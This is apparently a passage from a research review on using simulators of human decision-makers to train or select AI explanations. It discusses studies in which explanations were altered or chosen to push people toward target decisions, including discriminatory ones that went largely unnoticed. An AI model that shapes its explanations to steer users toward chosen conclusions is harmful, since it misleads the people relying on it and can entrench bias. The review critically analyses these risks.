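Qwen may have been a poor substitute for the volunteers partly because its developers trained it to be a helpful assistant. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *ODYSSIM* that such training makes models too agreeable and too uniform to imitate people well, and that prompting alone doesn't fix this. They trained models on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, including online discussions, role-play and psychology experiments. When a conversation didn't describe its speakers, a model wrote who they were and what they wanted.

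One of their tests measures perplexity on text written by people. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The ordinary Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 12.5, no better than the version half its size, which scored 12.0. After training on the human interactions, the larger model scored 4.95. After further training on specific tasks, the finished model came first or tied for first on 8 of 23 tests of simulating people, more than any other model.

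The finished model also did well at playing the users of AI agents, which it had not been trained to do. On tau-USI, an evaluation of simulated users for agents that work with software tools, it scored 93.2 for how closely its reactions matched those of real users, who scored 93.5. That is much closer to human behaviour than Qwen came in the hint experiment. But tau-USI tests whether a model reacts like a customer in a conversation, not whether it makes the same mistakes as a volunteer who reads a post and a hint. Zhou and colleagues also relied on a huge amount of human data, though their approach may let researchers reuse records of human behaviour from elsewhere instead of collecting new decisions for every task. Nobody has yet trained explanations against a model of this kind and tested them on people's decisions.

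### Where an artificial reader may be enough

The surrogate reader of Band and colleagues had a simple task. If a paragraph gives one answer a 60% chance and another 30%, almost anyone who reads it literally will report the same numbers. Hints about AI writing require much more interpretation. One AI-written post in the HD-RL study uses the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too" about starting a new job. A hint could describe this as a neatly balanced emotional contrast, which suggests a machine, or as informal emotive language, which suggests a person. Which description persuades people, and how strongly, depends on their beliefs about AI writing, which can't be determined from the text alone.

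Easy reading is not enough, however. The verdict in the moderation study was a single word, and people still didn't follow it. An artificial reader is safest where people also act on what they read, such as a traveller following directions in an unfamiliar city. It should also be able to reach the answer only through the explanation. The surrogate reader came close to this because it could choose only among answers in the paragraph, whereas Qwen could judge each post without the explanation.

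Developers can also use an artificial reader for training and ask people only to check the result. If one set of explanations leads to 50% accuracy and another to 60%, developers would need about 390 independent decisions on each set to detect the difference four times out of five. They would need somewhat more if the same people made repeated decisions, but still only a small fraction of the 21,263 decisions used to build HD-RL's simulator.

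## Explanations altered or selected to produce a chosen decision

HD-RL fitted its simulator to 21,263 decisions, but explanations chosen using simulators fitted to about a thousand can also change what people decide. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) fitted four simulators to roughly a thousand decisions each and used them to replace the explanations that normally accompany an AI's advice. They searched for an explanation for each new case instead of training a policy, choosing the one the simulator predicted was most likely to lead people to a particular decision. Shu and colleagues call such methods inference-time interventions because they act while people are using the system.

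Unlike HD-RL's training posts, a new case has no known answer, so the designer of an inference-time method has to choose a target decision, the action the explanation should get people to take. The target may be a good guess at the truth, but the method works the same way if it isn't.

### Searching for persuasive scores

In one of Li and Yin's tasks, participants decided whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw seven facts about the person, such as age, education and occupation, along with an AI's recommendation and a score for each fact. Normally, the scores estimate how strongly each fact counted for or against a high income in the AI's calculation. Two standard methods for producing them are LIME, which fits a simple model to the AI's behaviour on similar cases, and SHAP, which divides the AI's output among the facts.

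The simulator $S_\phi(a\mid x,m,e)$ is a two-layer neural network. Its inputs are the facts $x$, the AI's recommendation $m$ (+1 or −1), the scores $e$, and the products $x\odot e$, which multiply each fact by its score. The products let the simulator represent people paying more attention to facts with large scores.

To find scores that favour a target decision $a^*$, the program starts from random numbers between −1 and 1 and repeatedly adjusts them:

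$$e \leftarrow e-\eta\,\nabla_e\big[-\log S_\phi(a^*\mid x,m,e)+\lambda\,C(e,m)\big]$$

Each step moves the scores in the direction that most increases the predicted chance of the target decision. The search ends after 100 steps, or earlier if that chance passes about 90%. The program runs the search five times and averages the results. Gradients work here, as with the faces in the loan experiment, because a score can change by a tiny amount.

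The term $C$ is 0 if the sum of the scores has the same sign as the AI's recommendation, and 1 otherwise. It is meant to make the scores support the recommendation on balance, even when the target is the opposite decision. Suppose the AI recommends "above $50,000" and the target is "below". Scores of −0.6 for education, −0.4 for occupation, 0 for gender and +0.3 for each of the other four facts add up to +0.2, which supports the recommendation. But someone who cares mainly about education and occupation will see two good reasons to reject the recommendation.

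This constraint is weak. $C$ changes only where the sum changes sign, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide the search, unless the program used a smoother version. In the appendix, Li and Yin report that when the target was discriminatory, the correlation between the sum of the scores and the AI's predictions was between 0.38 and 0.73, depending on the task, compared with 0.88 to 0.97 for SHAP and 0.40 to 0.78 for LIME. Checking whether the scores add up to the recommendation would therefore do little to distinguish the new scores from LIME's.

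Even scores that add up no longer describe the AI model. The search uses the AI's recommendation but has no access to the model, so two models that reached the same recommendation for different reasons would get the same scores. If the simulator predicts that people will ignore the score for some fact, that score stays near its random starting value. The average of five such values still has a typical size of about 0.26. A participant might mistake this noise for a modest effect of, say, working hours.

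### Two targets for the same simulators

For each simulator, Li and Yin collected data from between 42 and 80 people, who each made 15 decisions. These people saw LIME scores, SHAP scores, or versions in which the researchers had randomly hidden or enlarged some scores to vary the data.

| Question | AI's accuracy | People who supplied decisions | Simulator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | 76% | 78 | 74% |
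| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 62% | 80 | 79% |
| Is this text biased? | 79% | 72 | 65% |
| Is this text toxic? | 86% | 42 | 76% |

The simulator's accuracy is the share of people's decisions it predicted correctly in cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of its training. These figures don't show how well it predicted the effect of the scores. If people followed the AI's recommendation three times in four, a simulator that ignored the scores and always predicted agreement would be 75% accurate. Better evidence comes from new participants, whose decisions changed with the scores.

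Li and Yin first chose a discriminatory target for each task. For income, the target was "above" for every man and "below" for every woman. For reoffending, it was "yes" for every Black defendant and "no" for every white one. In the text tasks, the target was to call texts biased if they leaned Democratic but not if they leaned Republican, and toxic if they targeted white people but not if they targeted Black people. Every group of participants saw the same AI recommendations, so only the scores differed.

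The researchers measured unfairness by comparing error rates between groups. In the income task, a false positive is a low earner whom participants judge to have a high income. If this happens to 30% of low-earning men and 15% of low-earning women, the difference is 15 percentage points. They made the same comparison for false negatives.

For the second experiment, the target was a decision that combined the AI's prediction with people's own judgement. Suppose the AI puts the chance of a high income at 60%, but a person working alone would say "low". If people say "low" for 80% of low earners and 30% of high earners, Bayes' rule gives

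$$\Pr(\text{high})=\frac{0.6\times0.3}{0.6\times0.3+0.4\times0.8}=0.36$$

The target is then "low", and the scores should lead people to reject the AI's recommendation. In Li and Yin's tests, such combined decisions were generally more accurate than those made by people or the AI alone.

| Task | Effect of the discriminatory target on fairness | Effect of the combined target on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
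| Income | Less fair on false positives (p < 0.05) | Significantly higher |
| Reoffending | Less fair on false positives (p < 0.05) | Significantly higher |
| Biased text | Less fair on false negatives (p < 0.01) | Significantly higher |
| Toxic text | Less fair on false positives, marginally (p < 0.1) | No significant difference |

All comparisons are with people who saw LIME or SHAP scores. Accuracy in the toxicity task was already above 80% with ordinary scores, which left little room for improvement. The evidence of discrimination is somewhat uneven because each task shows an effect on only one of the two error rates, but all four effects are in the intended direction.

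The accuracy gains don't show that people understood the cases or the AI any better. The new scores convey some of the information in the combined decision that is missing from both the AI's recommendation and its ordinary explanation. A simpler system could have shown people the combined decision directly, but Li and Yin did not test this, so it is unknown how much conveying it through the scores adds. It might add something, because people often ignore good advice, as the moderators did in the ComplLLM experiment.

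### What participants noticed

After the task, participants rated their trust in the AI and rated the explanations for usefulness, transparency, ease of understanding, satisfaction and fit with their own reasoning. The new scores and the ordinary ones received similar ratings with both targets. The clearest exception was the toxicity task with the discriminatory target, where people trusted the AI significantly more with LIME's scores (p < 0.01), as Li and Yin report in the appendix. They also rated LIME's scores as fitting their own reasoning slightly better, but this difference was only marginally significant.

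Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to detect anything abnormal. However, each participant saw only one kind of explanation and rated its quality, and the survey did not ask whether someone had tampered with it. A lack of significant differences among groups of 46 to 92 people also doesn't prove that the ratings were equal. Still, users of a real system, like the participants, rarely have a second explanation to compare. Asking them whether an explanation is useful or transparent would be a poor way to find out whether it has made their decisions worse.

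### Choosing from 512 combinations

A system can also steer people by choosing which explanations to show, without changing any of them. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, used a system called X-Selector to do this in a stock-trading game. Players started with three million virtual yen and traded one company's shares for 60 days. Each day, they looked at a price chart and entered a trade. They then saw an AI's probabilities that the price would rise, fall or stay about the same, with some explanations, and could revise the trade.

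There were nine possible explanations per day. Three were heat maps showing which parts of the chart supported each prediction, and six were sentences by GPT-4V, two arguing for each prediction. X-Selector could show or hide each of them, which gives $2^9=512$ combinations. A separate trading policy, which had learned by reinforcement learning to make money from the AI's predictions, supplied the target trade $a_{\mathrm{AI}}$. Players never saw this trade. X-Selector chose the combination that minimised

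$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim S_\phi(\cdot\mid x,e)}[a]-a_{\mathrm{AI}}\,\big|$$

which is the gap between the trade the simulator expected from the player and the one the policy preferred. If the policy wanted a moderate purchase, for example, X-Selector might show one heat map in favour of buying and no sentences.

The simulator's predictions had a correlation of 0.429 with people's decisions, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation. That can still be enough for choosing explanations. If the effects and the errors are normally distributed, explanations chosen with this simulator would shift decisions on average 43% as far as those chosen with a perfect predictor. The true figure may be lower, because some of the correlation probably comes from differences between days and between players, which don't help in choosing what to show one player on one day. X-Selector also had an easier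 task than HD-RL, because its simulator never had to predict reactions to a new chart. More than 300 people had already played through the same days, and the simulator took the date as an input.

Fukuchi and Yamada tested X-Selector on two stretches of the company's price history. The AI's predictions were right 75.0% of the time in one and 33.3% of the time in the other, which is no better than guessing among three options. The comparison groups came from an earlier experiment, in which some players saw all nine explanations each day and others saw only those for the AI's most likely prediction.

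With the accurate AI, the 39 people who used X-Selector made trades closer to the policy's than either comparison group did, and they generally earned more. They did worse at first. The price was rising, and players who saw only explanations for the most likely prediction got reasons to buy on twelve days in a row. The X-Selector group overtook those players on day 16, when the price fell sharply.

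With the inaccurate AI, the 35 people who used X-Selector earned about as much as those who saw explanations for the most likely prediction, and less than those who saw all nine explanations. Seeing arguments for all three outcomes may have helped players notice that the AI's top prediction was doubtful. Fukuchi and Yamada don't report significance tests for these comparisons, and with groups of 31 to 40 people, the differences in earnings could partly be due to chance.

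In an earlier version of *Dynamic Explanation Selection Towards Successful User-Decision Support with Explainable AI*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) say that X-Selector stopped helping because the AI's poor predictions led to poor target trades, so the system misled people. The final version complicates this account, because X-Selector did not bring players any closer to the policy's trades in this scenario. Players may have noticed that the AI was unreliable and disregarded the guidance, but they did not trade well either. The correlation between how closely players followed the policy and how much money they ended with was only 0.048, so there would have been little reason to expect higher earnings even if X-Selector had raised agreement.

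### Why agreement with the AI is a poor target

The problem is easiest to see with two options. Suppose the AI is right on a share $q$ of cases, and an explanation makes an extra share $\delta$ of people agree with it on every case. Accuracy rises by $\delta$ where the AI is right and falls by $\delta$ where it is wrong:

$$\Delta\,\text{accuracy}=q\,\delta-(1-q)\,\delta=(2q-1)\,\delta$$

If people's agreement with the AI rises by 10 percentage points, their accuracy rises by 5 points when the AI is right 75% of the time, stays the same when it is right half the time, and falls by 2 points when it is right 40% of the time. If the AI is right less than 75% of the time, accuracy rises by less than half as much as agreement, if it rises at all.

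*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found this kind of pattern without a simulator. Its 320 participants predicted people's incomes or students' exam results with advice from GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Adding a written explanation made them follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly change their accuracy. By the formula, 5 extra percentage points of agreement would have raised accuracy by only about 2 points, probably too little for the experiment to detect. An exploratory analysis also suggested that more persuasive explanations made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

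An experiment related to X-Selector tested the choice of target more directly. In *Dynamic Explanation Emphasis in Human-XAI Interaction with Communication Robot* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024), a small robot read explanations aloud to people playing a 45-day trading game. The robot emphasised some explanations by raising its voice, swinging its arm and lighting up its eyes, and a simulator chose which ones. One group's target was always correct because it used the next day's price. Another group's target came from a learned trading policy. An earlier group instead heard random emphasis, weighted by the AI's predictions.

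| Target for the robot's emphasis | People | Average final assets, from 1,000,000 yen |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 53 | 1,026,300 |
| None (random emphasis) | 88 | 1,015,200 |
| Learned trading policy | 51 | 1,011,400 |

The first and last groups had the same robot and simulator, so the target was the only planned difference between them. The gap of 14,900 yen is about 1.9 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The always-correct target is unavailable outside an experiment because it requires knowing tomorrow's price.

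Anyone who copied the learned policy exactly would have gained 90,000 yen, more than most participants earned. *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024), a later analysis, sorts the 51 players with this target into four groups by their trading patterns. Sixteen followed the policy closely and earned the most. Ten traded little and followed it only loosely, but earned the second most. Fourteen followed it more closely than these ten, but sold too late when prices fell and earned less. The remaining eleven did worst, and in the first half of the game they tended to do the opposite of what the policy prescribed.

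Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the robot's repeated emphasis on the same point made some players feel pushed, and that these players turned against it after losing money. Li and Yin's participants showed little sign of suspicion, but they apparently learned the correct answers only during practice, whereas Fukuchi and Yamada's players saw every day whether the price had moved as the robot implied. People may therefore recognize bad guidance when they can quickly see the results, which they can't when predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

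### Selecting written arguments

Li, Yin and three colleagues extended their approach from scores to text in *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). They returned to the income and reoffending tasks and had GPT-4 write a short analysis of how each fact might have contributed to the AI's recommendation. These analyses were GPT-4's own interpretations, so they didn't necessarily match the AI's reasons. Showing people all the analyses, or one at a time in random order, did not significantly improve their accuracy.

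The researchers then fitted a simulator to the decisions of the people who had seen the analyses one at a time (45 people for income and 40 for reoffending, with 15 decisions each). It keeps a running estimate of the person's state of mind and updates it after each analysis, depending on whether the person agrees. It predicted final decisions with 74% accuracy for income and 71% for reoffending. The value of showing an analysis $r$ is

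$$U(r)=\log\frac{\Pr(\text{target decision after reading }r)}{\Pr(\text{target decision before reading }r)}$$

The values of successive analyses add up to the log of the total change, so the program can plan several steps ahead. It stops when no remaining analysis is likely to bring the person closer to the target. The target again combined the AI's recommendation with the person's own judgement, which a second fitted model predicted.

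In a test where 447 people judged income cases and 397 judged reoffending cases, people were significantly more accurate with selected analyses than with analyses shown in random order or in order of importance to the AI. They also accepted fewer wrong recommendations than any other group that saw the AI's advice. They read fewer analyses too, about three per income case compared with nearly five in the other two orders. A further experiment kept the number of analyses equal, and selection still produced higher accuracy, so brevity wasn't the main cause. For reoffending, however, accuracy with selected analyses was not significantly higher than when people saw the AI's recommendation with no analyses.

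Each analysis might be reasonable by itself, but the program mainly showed people the ones that supported the target decision. When the target matched the AI's recommendation, 64% of the selected analyses for income and 69% of those for reoffending supported the recommendation. When the target was the opposite, only 11% and 15% did. To convince people that someone had a high income, the program often selected an analysis noting that the person was male. To convince them otherwise, it often selected one noting that the person was divorced.

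The program selected analyses to match the target, whether or not the target was correct. When the AI's recommendation about reoffending was wrong, 37% of the selected analyses still supported it, compared with 21% for income. This was probably because the target was often wrong too. People who relied on the analyses in those cases would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

### What makes a target worth reaching

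These simulators predicted people only moderately well, yet people's decisions usually moved in the chosen direction. Li and Yin used the same four simulators to make decisions more accurate and to make them more discriminatory, changing only the target. A better simulator would have made both versions more effective. Other researchers have begun to study explanations as a means of attack. *When AI Persuades* (2026) extends the concern from an explanation's content to its tone and visual emphasis. Whether steering people is acceptable even with a good target is a separate question.

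Steering people toward a target that is usually right can still make their decisions worse. Suppose the target is right in 75% of all cases. People already agree with it in 80% of cases, and it is right in 85% of those. In the remaining 20%, the target is right only 35% of the time, while people are right 65% of the time. Without steering, people would be right in 81% of all cases. A perfectly persuasive explanation would change their decisions only where they disagree with the target, lowering their overall accuracy to 75%.

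Combining human and AI judgements is meant to avoid this by siding with whichever is more likely to be right in each case. Li and colleagues point out two situations where it may not work. If the AI learned from past human decisions, it may make the same mistakes as people, so combining them corrects little. If one side is much more accurate than the other, the combination may be no better than the stronger side alone. They recommend first collecting people's unaided decisions on a sample of cases and checking whether the combined decisions are more accurate. This check requires cases with known answers but no simulator, and it can rule out a bad target before anyone sees an explanation designed to promote it.

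## What must hold for the simulator to stand in for people

A persuasive explanation does harm when its target decision is wrong. HD-RL's training posts have known labels, so its target is always right, and any gap between predicted and real accuracy comes from the simulator. Let $J_S$ be the accuracy that the simulator predicts for a policy's explanations. Then

$$J_S(\theta)-J_H(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,S_\phi(a=y\mid x,e)-P_H(a=y\mid x,e)\,], \qquad (x,y)\sim D, \quad e\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$$

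The right-hand side is the simulator's average error on the explanations that the trained policy writes. The explanations in the recorded data don't appear in it, so a low error on those helps only if the policy's explanations are similar. In the final test, the simulator of Shu and colleagues predicted 71.2% accuracy with HD-RL's hints and readers reached 63.7%, an average error of 7.5 points. (Even an average error of zero could hide large errors on individual hints, because overestimates and underestimates cancel.)

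A simulator can predict the recorded data well and still fail when a policy is trained against it. Suppose 95% of the recorded hints quote phrases from the post and 5% give its comma count. Readers are right 55% of the time with quoting hints and 50% with counting hints, but the simulator predicts 55% and 80%. On the recorded data, it overestimates accuracy by only 1.5 points on average, and its log loss is about 0.01 above the lowest possible. But training favours hints with high predicted accuracy. Once the policy writes only counting hints, predicted accuracy is 80% and real accuracy has fallen to 50%.

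### Cause and correlation

Training changes the hints to change decisions, so the simulator has to predict what changing the hints would cause. Recorded decisions can suggest an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose a website shows hints only to readers who ask for them, and only unsure readers ask. If unsure readers are right 50% of the time and confident readers 70%, with or without hints, then hints will appear to lower accuracy by 20 percentage points.

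Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe a similar problem with preference data. Medical experts tend to ask a chatbot about specialised topics, so they get answers full of jargon, and they may also like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained without information about who gave each rating could score jargon highly for everyone.

Researchers can avoid this by assigning explanations independently of who reads them. Volunteers on Shu and colleagues' website did not choose their posts or hints. The site served the post-hint pairs with the fewest decisions first. If all 5,424 pairs were available from the start, nearly every pair had one reader before any had a second, so a change in the site's visitors over the four months would have affected all pairs about equally.

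Assigning whole explanations fairly still doesn't separate the effects of their parts. Shu and colleagues pooled hints from all six methods of writing them, then compared the wording of hints where most readers were right with the wording of the rest. For AI posts, phrases containing "broad", such as "broad requests", appeared in 10.2% of the successful hints and 5.5% of the others. The word may have helped readers notice vague writing. But readers of HD-RL's hints were the most accurate, so any word common in those hints would turn up often in successful hints, even if it had no effect.

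A simulator can make the same mistake. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that a model can predict responses to unseen texts that combine features it has already seen, but only if the data contains those features in different combinations. If every long hint is also a specific one, we can't tell from the data whether length or specificity persuades readers, and training may lengthen the hints without making them more persuasive. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned rewards often pick up features that merely accompany preferred behaviour, then fail when the features and the behaviour no longer occur together. Its method adds a reason to each preference, such as "avoids collisions". The resulting rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of other methods when conditions changed.

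Li and Yin dealt with this more directly by randomly hiding or enlarging some of the scores that participants saw. Researchers could do the same with hints by removing one bullet point at a time. The loan simulator was more prone to such mistakes because its only input was the face.

### Coverage of the new explanations

The comma-counting example is a version of an older problem. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, 2015) studied how to use past records to predict how well a new policy will do, such as a new rule for choosing which ad a website shows each visitor. They point out that researchers typically fit a model of the rewards without knowing the new policy, so the model may be accurate for choices the policy rarely makes and inaccurate for those it makes often.

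They correct the model's predictions with recorded outcomes. Applied to explanations, their estimate of the new policy's accuracy is

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\hat r(x_k,\nu)+\frac{\nu(e_k\mid x_k)}{\mu(e_k\mid x_k)}\,\big(r_k-\hat r(x_k,e_k)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r(x_k,\nu)$ is the accuracy that the model predicts for the new policy $\nu$ on case $x_k$. The outcome $r_k$ is 1 if the recorded decision was right and 0 otherwise, so the last bracket is the model's error on that decision. The ratio compares how likely the new policy is to choose explanation $e_k$ with how likely the old procedure $\mu$ was to choose it.

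In the example, each counting hint gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 and each quoting hint a weight of 0. The simulator overestimated accuracy by 30 points on counting hints, so the correction lowers the estimate from 80% to 50%, the true value. But with 1,000 recorded decisions, the correction depends on only about 50 of them, so the estimate has a standard error of about 8 points.

The method requires that every explanation the new policy might choose had some chance of appearing in the data. This is easy to arrange when choosing among a few advertisements, but much harder with free text, because two models will almost never write exactly the same hints. HD-RL instead depends on new hints resembling old ones, and the fixed "Look for" format makes them more alike. But training moved the policy toward hints that were relatively rare in the data. Hints that pointed toward an AI author accompanied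 only about one in seven of the recorded decisions on AI posts, or roughly 1,500 decisions. After training, 81.4% of HD-RL's hints for AI posts pointed that way.

X-Selector could only show or hide nine prepared explanations a day, so it had fewer options than a policy that writes freely. Training such a policy requires new decisions from people who are shown its explanations, which is the main reason to refit a simulator during training.

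### Whose decisions the simulator predicts

Shu and colleagues' volunteers were unpaid visitors to a website that hosts experiments on detecting fake media. The final test drew its readers from the same website, so its results support using the hints there but are weaker evidence for using them with lecturers checking essays or people who use chatbots every day. The site identified volunteers only by an anonymous browser token and collected no demographic information, so researchers can't check how the volunteers differed from another group or reweight their decisions to match it.

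Differences between readers could matter. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites a study by Chein and colleagues in which fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was strongly associated with recognising AI text, but empathy and social-media use were not. Language proficiency and familiarity with AI output probably matter too. For example, a hint about awkward idioms may not help someone still learning the language very much.

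Even within the website's population, frequent participants influence the simulator more than others, because every recorded decision counts equally in the fitting. The 5% of volunteers who made more than 25 decisions supplied at least roughly 15% of the data.

### When people change

People also change over time. Shu and colleagues' site showed volunteers the right answer after every decision, so they could learn as they went. But in the final test, the log-odds of a correct decision rose by only 0.002 per decision (p = .168), which is about half a percentage point of accuracy over ten decisions. Even the top of the confidence interval is only about one point.

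People may still be able to learn the task. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned participants to get feedback after each text or only at the end. Those with immediate feedback became significantly more accurate and better at judging their own ability. Many had started with wrong ideas about AI writing, such as how stiff its style would be. Shu and colleagues' readers made only about 12 decisions each, which may have been too few to learn from. Their statistical model also estimates a single learning rate for all seven conditions, so it can't show whether people came to trust HD-RL's hints in particular.

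Readers might well come to trust HD-RL's hints more with longer use. The hints in the original data usually pointed the wrong way on AI posts, so feedback gave volunteers a reason to distrust them. HD-RL's hints are helpful more often, so feedback would give readers a reason to follow them. The simulator learned only from people who had seen the original hints.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in research on economic rules, where finding good rules requires good models of people, and those models need data from people living under those rules. In one game, players with unequal incomes decide how much to pay into a common fund, and an AI system decides how to share it out. The researchers trained the system against neural networks that imitated people who had played under older rules. The learned rule still worked with new human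 players, who voted for it more often than for a range of alternatives. A later project started with random rules and repeated the data collection and training about seven times. It also produced a rule that was more popular than strong rules people had designed.

Tacchetti and colleagues add that participants who know their behaviour will train a system may try to influence it. An unpaid volunteer on a research website has little reason to do so, but a student has more if the resulting hints may later be used on their own essays.

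### Advice for someone who learns

If people learn, the best explanation for the current decision may differ from the best one over many decisions. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, analyse this mathematically. In their example, an algorithm chooses which of three medical tests a doctor will see. The doctor then estimates a patient's risk by multiplying each result by a weight and adding them up. The correct weights $a_i$ are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor uses weights $h_i$ of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. With standardised, independent test results, the doctor's average squared error is

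$$\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} a_i^2+\sum_{i\ \text{shown}}(a_i-h_i)^2$$

Showing a test gives the doctor its information but also adds any error in how the doctor interprets it. Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor overreacts to it so strongly that showing it makes the estimate worse. For a single patient, the algorithm should show only tests 2 and 3.

Now suppose the doctor learns a test's correct weight after using it once.

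| Tests shown | Error, first patient | Error, each later patient | Total for two patients | Total for three patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.0925 | 0.09 | 0.1825 | 0.2725 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.2525 | 0 | 0.2525 | 0.2525 |

Showing all three tests from the start is the better choice from the third patient on. Noti and colleagues multiply the importance of each successive decision by a factor $\delta$, which can be read as the chance of another patient. For this fast learner, showing test 1 is better under their formulas if $\delta$ is above 0.64, or just under three patients on average. If each use corrects only a tenth of the remaining error in the doctor's weight, $\delta$ must be above 0.90, or about ten patients.

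Errors in the algorithm's model of the doctor matter only if they change which tests the algorithm shows. If the model set the doctor's weight for test 3 at 0.25, the algorithm would hide that test, and the error for a single patient would rise only from 0.0925 to 0.10. If the model predicted that the doctor would interpret test 1 correctly, the algorithm would show that test, and the error would rise to 0.2525.

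These results assume that people's beliefs always move toward the truth with experience, and Noti and colleagues did not test the results on people. HD-RL's reward counts only the current decision, which corresponds to $\delta=0$, so a hint would get no extra reward for teaching readers something useful for later posts.

### Averages that hide a minority

The simulator predicts the share of all readers who will decide correctly, so it can favour an explanation that harms some of them. For example, if 80% of readers are native speakers and 20% are not, an explanation that helps the native speakers but harms the others could still raise the predicted share.

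| Hint | Native speakers | Other readers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to unusual idioms | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| Points to missing details | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Training would favour the hint about idioms because its average is higher. But non-native speakers would do worse with that hint than by guessing, and 20 points worse than with the other hint. A simulator that took the reader's group as an input could support a policy that gave each group its better hint, for an average of 68%.

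Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend estimating effects for subgroups as well as for the whole population, which requires recording information about the people. Shu and colleagues' statistical model allows some people to be more accurate than others overall, but it doesn't estimate whether HD-RL's hints help some people and mislead others. In the moderation study, Guo and colleagues estimated how much the effect varied between people, and the variation was about as large as the average benefit.

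Personalisation is easier when one person makes many decisions. In the point-cloud experiment, Hilgard and colleagues adjusted the viewing angle using each student's own answers. HD-RL had about nine decisions per volunteer, too few to learn much about individuals, though it might have learned about groups.

### The right answer and the right utility

Training also needs a correct answer for each case, and that answer may be a matter of opinion. The moderation study used the annotators' majority rating, so training rewarded signals that helped people agree with that majority.

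Even with perfect labels, accuracy may be the wrong thing to maximise. A lecturer who accuses an honest student does more harm than one who misses an AI-written essay. Among the seven conditions in Shu and colleagues' final test, HD-RL's readers made the fewest mistakes of both kinds, so HD-RL would rank first however one weighted them. But its readers still mistook 33.3% of human posts for AI writing and missed 39.2% of AI posts. Let a false accusation cost $c$ times as much as a missed AI post. For one post of each kind, the expected cost is

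$$0.392+0.333\,c$$

Someone who never accuses anyone has a cost of exactly 1. If $c$ is above about 1.8, that person does better than HD-RL's readers.

The share of AI posts also matters. If only 10% of posts were by an AI and readers behaved as they did in the test, they would be right 66% of the time with HD-RL's hints. Always answering "human-written" would make them right 90% of the time. Readers who knew that AI posts were rare would presumably press "AI-written" less often, but the simulator has no data on how much less.

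Trainers can't account for some errors being worse than others simply by multiplying the reward for human posts by five. GRPO divides the rewards for each post by their standard deviation, so the factor cancels out, except that it changes the relative weight of any penalties in the reward. Trainers would have to sample human posts more often or remove the division.

### Learning from recorded interactions

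Buçinca and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using offline reinforcement learning to choose among a few kinds of help instead of writing new explanations. Participants decided which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person, such as an overweight cook who wanted to become more flexible. They got either no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation on request. Buçinca and colleagues preferred real records to a simulator because they thought researchers knew too little about how people use AI advice. For instance, explanations generally don't help people judge when to trust an AI, though many researchers had assumed they would.

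The method sorts each decision into one of 64 situations. These depend on the topic of the question, whether the AI is right, how much the person knew at the start, how well they have done on the topic so far, and their need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how inclined someone is to think hard. For each situation $s$ and kind of help $a$, the program keeps a value $Q(s,a)$ and updates it after each recorded decision:

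$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big), \qquad r=(1-\lambda)p+\lambda d$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the current decision is right, and $d$ is 1 if the person later answers a question on the same topic correctly without help. The step size is $\alpha$, the next situation is $s'$, and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. To maximise immediate accuracy, Buçinca and colleagues set both $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to 0. Each value in the table then approaches the share of correct decisions recorded for its situation and kind of help, so the table is itself a very simple model of human decisions. To maximise learning, they set $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$.

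Random assignment kept unsure people's tendency to seek more help from skewing the data, because the comparison is between people who had the button and people who didn't, whether or not they pressed it. For people low in need for cognition, offering help on request was not very different from offering none, since they pressed the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others.

Buçinca and colleagues then tested the resulting policies on new people, with separate policies for those low and high in need for cognition.

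| Comparison | First experiment (316 people) | Second experiment (964 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: accuracy policy against always giving a recommendation and explanation | Better for both groups | Better for both groups |
| Learning: learning policy against always giving a recommendation and explanation | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Learning: learning policy against accuracy policy | Better only for people low in need for cognition | No significant difference |

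In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition reached 75% accuracy with the accuracy policy, compared with 71.4% for the AI and 59% for people alone. In the second, people low in need for cognition reached 77%, compared with 73% for the AI. Learning was harder to improve than accuracy, and Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the second experiment gave people too little practice, with 15 assisted questions instead of 21. Explanations without recommendations taught people low in need for cognition more than recommendations with explanations did, but they also led these people to follow the AI more often when it was wrong.

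The accuracy gains depend on the policies' input including whether the AI was right on each question, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They used this information as a simple substitute for a measure of the AI's uncertainty. The policies improved accuracy largely by withholding help when the AI was wrong. A real system would have only an estimate of its own reliability, so it would sometimes withhold good advice or show bad advice.

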